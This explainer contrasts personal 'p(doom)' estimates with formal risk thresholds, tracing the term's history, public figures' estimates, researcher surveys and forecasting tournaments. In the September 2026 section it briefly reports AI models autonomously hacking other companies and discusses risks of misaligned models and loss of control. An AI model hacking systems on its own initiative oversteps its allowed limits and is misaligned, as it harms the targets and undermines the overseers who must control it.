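# From personal estimates of AI doom to numerical limits on acceptable risk

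## What is a p(doom), and how does it differ from a limit on acceptable risk?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The term started among people who debated AI online and has since spread to newspapers and legislatures.

A limit on acceptable risk is the highest probability of disaster that someone would permit, whereas a p(doom) is someone's estimate of how probable disaster is. A person can state either without the other. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power set limits in advance on the probability of a serious accident. Since about 2023, some researchers and policymakers have wanted a similar limit on the risk that an AI developer may impose on everybody else.

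One example of a p(doom) is Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade is above 10%, reported in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger leads research at the AI developer Anthropic on making AI systems act as their makers intend. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he also called the risk from existing models "low". His estimate therefore covers a decade of AI development, mostly involving models that nobody has built yet, and doesn't measure the danger of any particular product.

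### Degrees of belief and observed frequencies

The 10% is not a frequency. A frequency is the share of cases in which an event occurred. If 30 of the 1,000 houses in a district flooded last year, the frequency of flooding was 3%, and the thousand houses are the reference class, the set of cases counted. For human extinction the count is zero, as it would be for any observer able to do the counting. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer from the volunteer-run site AISafety.info, notes that one could get a base rate by widening the class to all species or to all causes of mass death, but advises treating such rates with caution. Choosing a class is a problem even when data are plentiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of its author's chance of living to 80. The frequency differs for men, non-smokers and male non-smokers, and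 the frequencies alone don't determine which one to use.

Hubinger offered a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Philosophers have long explained credences through betting. Your credence in an event is p if you would be equally willing to buy or sell, at price p, a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A sports fan can give a team a 20% chance of winning even if the two sides have never met, and should then regard odds of 4 to 1 against that team as fair.

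This definition works poorly for doom, because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning bet. The usual fix is to define a person's credence as the price they consider fair for the bet, whether or not they ever make it. That keeps the idea meaningful for extinction, but it removes the incentive to be accurate that comes from having to pay when you lose.

A person's credences should still at least be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives 10% to extinction by an AI that escapes control, 5% to extinction by people misusing AI, and only 12% to one or the other, treating the two as mutually exclusive. A bettor could sell this person a $1 bet on each event, for $0.10 and $0.05, and buy from them a $1 bet on "either" for $0.12. The payouts would cancel, so the bettor would keep $0.03 whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and it can't be made against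 someone whose credences obey the rules of probability. But this test is weak, because one person at 1% and another at 90% can both pass if each is consistent and updates properly on new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a view requiring nothing more lacks a standard for judging degrees of belief against the world.

According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the major forms of technological risk analysis treat a probability as an objective frequency or a physical tendency, not merely as somebody's degree of belief. In practice the distinction is less clear. After long experience with a valve, engineers can treat its failure rate as more or less known, but for a new type of valve they rely on an expert's estimate. Risk figures for frontier AI are much closer to that kind of estimate.

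### Event, period and unit

In ordinary speech, a risk is anything bad that may or may not happen. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a narrower, technical definition that follows international safety standards: risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Many disciplines simply multiply the two, so the risk of an accident equals its probability times the number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces that usage to a 1975 American study of reactor safety.

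Multiplying likelihood by severity can hide how much people want to avoid large disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies amounts to 0.001 expected deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die amounts to 0.0005, so the second risk is half as large by this measure. A cautious person may still reasonably prefer the first risk, because it avoids the chance of fifty deaths. A regulator can respect that preference by setting a separate maximum likelihood for each level of severity, which is common practice for fatalities.

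A p(doom) specifies severity only through the word "doom", which people define differently. Some include a lasting dystopia, others count only extinction, and some leave out deliberate misuse of AI. The definition affects the estimate considerably. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which the same forecasters put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century at 2.1%, and the chance of AI causing extinction by then at 0.38%, less than a fifth as high.

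The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A steady 1% chance per year comes to about 9.6% over a decade and 63% over a century, so two people who say "1%" and "63%" without giving a period might agree completely. Many people also give a figure that assumes someone builds superhuman AI, which will be higher than their figure without that assumption.

Limits on risk also need a stated unit, and the people who write them usually give one. In American aviation, as Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The number would be meaningless without "per flight-hour". With that unit, a type of failure exactly at the limit would occur about once a century in a fleet that flies ten million hours a year. British nuclear regulators count per plant-year instead. For AI the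 unit might be a year, a company or the release of a model. The choice matters because a limit that looks strict for one release is much looser for a developer that releases twenty models a year.

A risk estimate states how likely and how severe a harm is, and it need not contain numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the forms that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows. An estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high impact", or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. Numbers are easier to compare and add up, but they can make a guess seem more precise than it is.

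### What someone believes and what someone may impose

A risk threshold, also called a risk limit or risk tolerance, is a stated maximum for the estimated risk that someone will accept. Before a consequential decision, such as whether to release a product, an organisation estimates the risk and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the organisation adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a template in which the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

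A p(doom) is a belief about what will happen, while a risk threshold is a rule about how much risk someone may impose on others. We can judge the belief by how well it matches events, but no event can make the rule true or false, though it can be too strict or too lax. Decision theorists similarly distinguish pessimism, which concerns the probabilities a person assigns, from cautiousness, which concerns how the person chooses given those probabilities. Two people who both expect a 10% chance of extinction may disagree about what to do. One may want development to stop, while the other thinks that stopping would only leave the work to less careful developers, or that the benefits are worth the risk.

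Hubinger's figure doesn't specify how much risk Anthropic may create, or even whether Anthropic's work raises or lowers the total risk. The aviation rule sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, but it isn't a forecast. An official can enforce it without any opinion about how many aircraft will crash next year, and may well suspect that some design fails the test.

Whether a risk is morally acceptable depends largely on whether it is imposed on others. A mountaineer who accepts a 1% chance of death wrongs nobody, but an employer who secretly exposes staff to the same chance wrongs them. Yet a ban on endangering others would be unworkable, since anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident dies. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how low the probability of a rights-violating harm must be for imposing that risk to violate no right. He doubted that any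 cut-off could be principled, because the same moral tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates a right and sets no minimum there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk proposes reciprocity as part of an answer. You may expose me to the dangers of your driving because I may expose you to the dangers of mine, within a system that leaves both of us better off.

AI development may not work that way. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the people carrying most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, and she compared technology executives to the bankers of 2008. If she is right, it matters a great deal who has the authority to set the limit, whereas anyone can hold a p(doom). Ziosi and colleagues observe that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit, rather than the manufacturers. Koessler and colleagues likewise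 think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds for AI, although they want companies to start experimenting with their own.

### The terms that AI companies use

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Because that level rises as models improve, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the category by capability rather than by a fixed amount of computing power. The definition also includes the agents and robots that developers build on such models.

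A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes all three as based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards, whatever the estimated probability of harm.

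Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. The danger from a model that can help design a toxin also depends on how many people want to make one, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. Developers can test a model's capabilities far more easily than they can estimate those other factors, so they have come to rely mainly on capability thresholds. These thresholds can still be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that applies when a model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber-attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", where "uplift" means added help to an attacker. The evaluation treats this as an implicit risk tolerance and criticizes the developer for never defining severe harm. It calls for an explicit maximum level of risk, ideally a probability together with a severity, kept separate from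 the capability trigger. OpenAI's 2023 framework added to the confusion by using the name "risk thresholds" for levels that it defined by capability.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Some researchers want developers to use one to show that the probability of catastrophe stays below a threshold for as long as a model is in service. The safety case would then contain both the estimate and the limit. It would not cover dangers that nobody has thought of, which is a serious gap for a technology this new.

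### Justifying the numbers and checking them

A p(doom) and a limit on acceptable risk need different kinds of justification. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability has no authority by itself, and that a government acting on one must be able to explain it to the public. Whoever sets a limit has to make choices that no measurement will settle, including how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty.

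A p(doom) is also hard for an outsider to check. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Tim Harford (2026) recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's method for holding forecasters to account, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. That method is of little use for a forecast that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, has since called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable", while conceding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

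Applying a limit means checking whether the estimated risk falls below it, so the limit is only as reliable as the estimate. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged such estimates for AI highly unreliable and advised companies to let them inform decisions but not determine them. They also noted that a threshold gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate.

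## Where did the habit of stating a p(doom) come from, and how did it spread?

Scholars estimated the probability of human extinction at least thirteen years before the earliest known use of "p(doom)". They treated AI as one of many dangers, and mostly wanted to persuade people that extinction deserved serious study.

### Estimates from before the term existed

In *The end is nigh*, the philosopher John Leslie (1996) put the risk that humankind will die out within five centuries at 40%. His first guess had been 5%, a "guesstimate" he reached by considering nuclear and biological war, ozone loss, runaway warming, new diseases, computers, and stranger possibilities such as an accident in a particle accelerator. Leslie noted that people working on AI often expected machines to overtake humans in the coming century, and that several thought it might be good if the machines replaced us altogether.

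Leslie raised his estimate from 5% to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which he credits to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. About one in ten of all the humans ever born is alive now. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today have a fairly ordinary place in human history. If it lasts for many more centuries, or settles the galaxy, we are among the first humans, perhaps the first 0.01% or less. Leslie thought we should be reluctant to believe we are so exceptional, and should therefore take early extinction more seriously than the dangers alone would suggest.

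The argument relies on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Leslie's revision from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 40% (odds of 2 to 3) multiplied the odds by about 13. But his own illustrative figures for the two probabilities of the evidence, one in ten and one in 10,000, give a multiplier of 1,000, which would raise the risk to about 98%. He didn't show a calculation for the 40% figure, which probably reflects his judgement more than the formula.

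Leslie's book *The End of the World*, which came out a month later, has a different number. In *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review in Times Higher Education, the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell quoted Leslie as "inclined to say" that the chance of surviving five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bracewell complained that Leslie discussed risk assessment at length but declined to combine the separate dangers mathematically, although actuaries routinely do this for people who face several causes of death. The reviewer in the London Review of Books, whose review is also titled *The End of the World*, found the book's questions about how people's thinking on risk and probability can go wrong the most interesting.

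In a paper written in 2001 and published in 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it would be misguided to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He gave no end date for this estimate, and it covered a wider range of outcomes than Leslie's. *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. A totalitarian world government that kept everybody alive but permanently held humanity back would count.

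Bostrom conceded that estimates of existential risk involve "a large helping of subjective judgment", and that people who think the risk is large may be more likely to write books about it. On his view, a risk exists whenever people have reason, given what they know, to assign some probability to a disaster. He therefore counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and although physicists now know that it couldn't have, nobody at the time could be sure.

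One of those books was *Our Final Century* (2003) by Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. Tickell's *A darker future for our pale blue dot* quotes its best-known claim, that the odds are "no better than 50-50" that our present civilisation will survive to the end of the century. Rees explained in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* that he was giving even odds of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it "unlikely that everyone is going to be wiped out". The book's subtitle misstated this as a 50-50 threat to humanity's survival. The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* called the figure "eye-catching" but largely a guess.

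In July 2008, participants in a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100, which included a separate question about AI. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median estimate of 19% for human extinction from any cause and 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI. Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology also had a median of 5%. The other risks had lower medians, including 4% for all wars together, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war.

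For superintelligent AI, the median estimate was 5% both for at least a billion deaths and for human extinction. For nuclear war, the median fell from 10% for at least a billion deaths to 1% for extinction, because most respondents could imagine survivors. The respondents apparently thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would go on to kill everyone, and later p(doom) figures are often based on the same assumption.

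Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people tend to give an event a higher total probability when they see the ways it could happen listed separately. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes.

People went on citing the survey for years anyway. In *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who put existential risk at 10% listed sources including the 2008 survey and the 2007 Stern Review on the economics of climate change. The Stern Review used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year as a modelling assumption, which works out at 9.5% over a century. A news article and a 2016 report cited these sources too. The person conceded that the evidence was weak and that the best of it was an informal survey.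 Several citations could make the figure look well supported even though they all led back to one questionnaire and one assumption.

### How stating a number became normal

Arguments about superhuman AI go back to online forums of the 1990s, according to the L.A. Times. Attaching probabilities to them became common on two websites, the blog Overcoming Bias and the discussion site LessWrong. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in 2006, and its other main writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who had co-founded a small institute to work on the dangers of AI. LessWrong grew out of the blog in 2009.

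Both sites were about errors of judgement, which Yudkowsky connected directly to the end of the world. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) observes that hardly anybody would prefer to destroy the world. Anyone who did destroy it would most likely do so by mistake, which is a reason to study how people make mistakes about risk.

Regular readers of the two sites treated belief as a matter of degree. They were supposed to start with a probability, revise it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrived, and state it. In 2007 Yudkowsky told readers of Overcoming Bias that a belief should lead them to expect particular observations, and that a belief which fits every possible observation is useless. A vague worry has the same fault. Harford gives the example of a pundit who announces that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis". This sounds authoritative,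 but the pundit hasn't said what would count as a crisis or set a deadline, so nobody can ever prove the pundit wrong.

A probability forecast with a deadline can be scored. One common method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. People get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone is well calibrated if events to which they give 20% happen about 20% of the time. Readers of LessWrong practised calibration as a skill.

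They also liked to bet. Hanson had long argued for betting markets on disputed scientific questions, since people who lose money when they are wrong have a reason to think harder. In 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan bet on whether AI would wipe out humanity by the start of 2030. Because Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings after an extinction, Caplan paid him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out humanity by then.

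These practices improve a person's judgement by giving feedback on many questions whose answers become known. Nobody can get such feedback on human extinction, so someone could become well calibrated on elections and scientific results without getting any better at judging whether superhuman AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2008 against presenting an intuition as a numerical probability, advice that many of his readers later ignored.

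Stating a number could still expose a disagreement and lead people to ask for reasons. In *Other Existential Risks*, an early LessWrong post, a user considered Yudkowsky's view that runaway superhuman intelligence was probably only decades away, and found no detailed explanation from him or his institute of why anyone should assign that a high probability. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had pressed Yudkowsky on the same point in a recorded conversation, and the user thought Yudkowsky's replies were weak. Another LessWrong member, "timtyler", pointed the user to a web page with his own worked estimate of the timing.

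AI researchers gave estimates too. In 2011 Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, answered questions about AI risk on LessWrong and put the danger between 5% and 50%. The range is too wide to be very informative about the danger, but it shows how uncertain a senior researcher was.

### Who first wrote "p(doom)"?

The earliest known use of the term is by the same Tim Tyler, a programmer. On 25 May 2009 he commented on one of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts and asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. He was a sceptic, and pointed out that people had been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and it hadn't happened. He wrote that "doom sells", and suspected that some of those who raised the alarm wanted to be heroes and that others wanted attention, mentioning Rees, whose 50% estimate had attracted it.

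Another commenter objected that the world's survival so far isn't evidence, presumably because nobody could have observed the alternative. Tyler replied that he was relying on how long it had survived. Nobody in the exchange asked what p(doom) meant. P(X) is ordinary notation for the probability of X, and writers already used "doom" to mean extinction, as Leslie did in 1996 when he wrote of the risk of "Doom Soon".

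In December 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose wrote about the term in the New York Times. The Canadian newspaper L'Express repeats the Times's account that a Boston programmer, Tyler, first used the term in 2009, but puts it in the conditional mood, as French-language newspapers do with claims they don't vouch for. That caution seems right. Tyler's comment survives with its date, so he certainly used the expression in 2009. It is much harder to establish that he was the first, since anyone familiar with the notation could have come up with it independently, in conversation or on a page that no longer exists. It is also unclear whether the people who made it popular more than a decade later got it from him.

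Yudkowsky objects to the habit of stating a p(doom), although L'Express credits him with popularising the term and many people have assumed the same. The LessWrong user who posted *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* had thought Yudkowsky more or less coined it and was surprised by his complaint. Yudkowsky had spent two decades telling people at parties to stop swapping made-up dates for when advanced AI would arrive. He wrote that when they finally seemed to listen, they invented p(doom) to swap instead. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

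Within this group the term was a convenient shorthand. People who had read the same arguments already had a similar picture of the danger, in which a superintelligent machine pursues a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, and harms everyone in the process. If one of them said 5% and another said 60%, they could go straight to the step on which they disagreed, while people who didn't know the arguments learned only the number.

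### Public figures give their numbers

The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) brought such estimates to more readers. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from AI and about one in six from all causes, but warned readers to treat these figures only as orders of magnitude. The term "p(doom)" became well known in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, which led many people to reconsider what AI could soon do. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and interviewers began asking prominent researchers and executives for their own estimates.

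Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists some of the answers, including Elon Musk's, which went as high as 20%. The following four are typical.

| Speaker | When and where | Figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI | April 2023, on his own blog | About 50% | Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI |
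| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | July 2023, to ABC News in Australia | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024, at a question session held by METR, which tests AI models | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI, as Axios describes it |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025, to Axios | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |

Each of these estimates describes a different event. Christiano's applies only after somebody builds powerful AI, and it covers much more than people dying. In the same post, he put the chance of AI taking over at only about 20%. But a British newspaper reported that Christiano, whom it called the "ChatGPT creator", saw a 50% chance of AI ending in "doom". It presented one of his numbers as his whole view and wrongly credited him with creating ChatGPT, which OpenAI released after he had left. Amodei's phrase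 could include anything from a lasting dictatorship to extinction.

Bengio explained how he had arrived at his figure of 20%. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn those abilities against humanity on a large scale. Those probabilities multiply to more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his estimate. Still, he had stated his assumptions, so people could dispute each one.

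Hinton's own impression was that the risk was above 50%, but he lowered his figure to 10–20% to allow for other people's views. That's a sensible way to form an opinion when well-informed people disagree with you, but it means the figures aren't independent of each other. If several experts each move towards what they take to be the common view, their answers will cluster, and an outsider may mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

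Other answers fell far outside the cluster. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the risk below 0.01% and thought an asteroid more likely to wipe us out. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.9% or higher within a hundred years. Lists of p(doom) figures also include 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, who formerly ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but he was commenting on other people's overconfidence, not giving his own estimate. He wrote in 2022 that, if transformative AI came soon, he would have little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

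By early 2024 guests at dinner parties in the San Francisco Bay Area were opening conversations with "What's your p(doom)?" An answer showed that the speaker had thought about AI and roughly which camp they belonged to. Harford puts small talk first among the uses of prediction and calls it "a kind of cognitive snack food". In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King mentions a joke that people whose figure was too low were no longer welcome in the cuddle piles at effective altruists' parties. He also notes that some people include nuclear war and climate change in p(doom), and that the podcaster Lex Fridman seems to mean the probability that AI kills us at any time in the future.

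### September 2026

The number reached a mass audience after a summer of bad news about AI. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, OpenAI disclosed in July that a model it was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own systems. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research.

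On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints most of his post on X, which gave no probability of doom. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that those who build AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He said that many at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but felt they must get there first because they trusted nobody else to be careful. He thought that agreements between American companies to slow down had become more feasible, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

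Evan Hubinger, who was staying at Anthropic, replied "Jacob is correct here" and personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence, meaning to make an AI far more capable than people act as its makers intend, and wasn't clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about what might come out of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

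To support "low", Hubinger cited Anthropic's latest risk report, from August. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, the report rated two risks as low: that a misaligned model would exploit a powerful organisation's systems, and that automated research would lead to a catastrophe initiated by the AI itself. But the company was less sure than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the reason it gave for one unreleased model, which was that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in what its models could do. Hubinger gave no percentage for the models Anthropic could test, only for ones that didn't exist yet.

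Fortune (2026) reported that a second Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, publicly backed Coxon. Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within the next few years. He added that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones. This was one insider's impression, and it could mean that people worry more as they learn more, or that the company promotes people who share its founders' fears.

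Coxon's post had passed 110 million views by the time Axios covered it the next day, and Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* later counted 164.8 million. Hubinger's had about 10 million, according to a BBC figure that International Business Times repeats. But his 10% made the headlines, and some newspapers misreported it. L'Express attributed it to Coxon. A summary above the L.A. Times article changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", and an Irish Times headline used "by 2030". These shorter periods more than double the implied annual risk, from about 1% if the 10% is spread evenly over ten years to well over 2% if it is spread over the time left in the decade.

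Some people thought the figure was publicity. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, in an offering that Axios said could value it at $2 trillion. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". In 2009, Tyler had suspected much the same of earlier prophets. The suspicion is reasonable in general but less convincing in this case. Leading researchers had given similar figures for years, when no share sale was near, and a company hoping to attract investors has little to gain from a senior employee announcing that it lacks a plan for its most dangerous product. None of that shows that 10% is right, since even a sincere estimate can be far off.

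Others read Hubinger's post as a threat. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated it as a statement of what the company was prepared to do to everyone else. Hubinger also hadn't described how the killing would happen, as GDN Online noted, so readers had no chain of events to examine and could only decide whether to trust him.

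Christiano also responded. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe. He now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and said that most people could die. His public statement was far more alarming than the separate percentages he had published for separate outcomes in 2023, and much harder to score for accuracy.

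Axios observed that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but that almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It compared this to a head of safety at Boeing telling you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People who heard Hubinger that way mistook his forecast for a level of risk that Anthropic had accepted on their behalf. Hubinger had not said that Anthropic accepted such a risk, but Coxon had come close to saying so. Coxon complained that the companies kept building despite the danger, and that a gamble of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging to brief other senators the following week.

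## What do surveys, forecasting panels and step-by-step models add to personal guesses?

Hubinger's personal estimate of 10% matched the median answer in a survey of AI researchers published the same month. Such surveys ask many people the same question. Other projects have had forecasters argue with each other, or have divided the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities.

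### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the third survey, conducted in autumn 2023, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI research venues. The survey asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

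The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If seven people out of ten say 5% and the other three say 40%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.5%. A newspaper can therefore accurately report either "5%" or "16%" from the same survey.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked another 661 respondents, chosen at random, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. This group gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, which were higher than the figures for the general question. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Describing a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A third group of 655 answered the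 general question with a limit of 100 years, and gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

Questions about timing produced a much larger inconsistency. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for machines being able to do every occupation until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also mention an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The estimates of those who first saw example odds of improbable events were lower by a factor of almost a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less affected by how a question is asked, but nobody has shown how much less.

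About 15% of the people whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, which is normal for a large expert survey, but people who were especially worried, or unworried, may have been more likely to reply. The audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was an extreme case of such selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) put the general question to the audience and told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after a talk by Soares, a co-author of the book, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range in about an hour. None of the ten self-described experts in the audience raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

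AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that 19,874 invitations were sent and 1,580 researchers remained in the analysis. The median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%, but the mean only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people like round numbers, a median can jump that much when a fairly small share of respondents change their minds. Employees of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found the researchers it invited.

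A researcher can assign a 10% probability to extinction or disempowerment and still worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites another study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk.

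Expertise in AI research doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting its progress. The December 2024 respondents' median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

### The persuasion tournament

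From June to October 2022, the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They recruited experts on nuclear weapons, disease, AI and other dangers, as well as superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers.

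*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risks from all causes by 2100. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were further apart on AI. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 0.38%, which The Irish Times cited in 2026, while the AI experts' median was about 3%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

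In April and May 2023 the organisers tried again with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were concerned about AI. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change somebody's mind. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point.

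The disagreement was partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, but thought this century was too soon.

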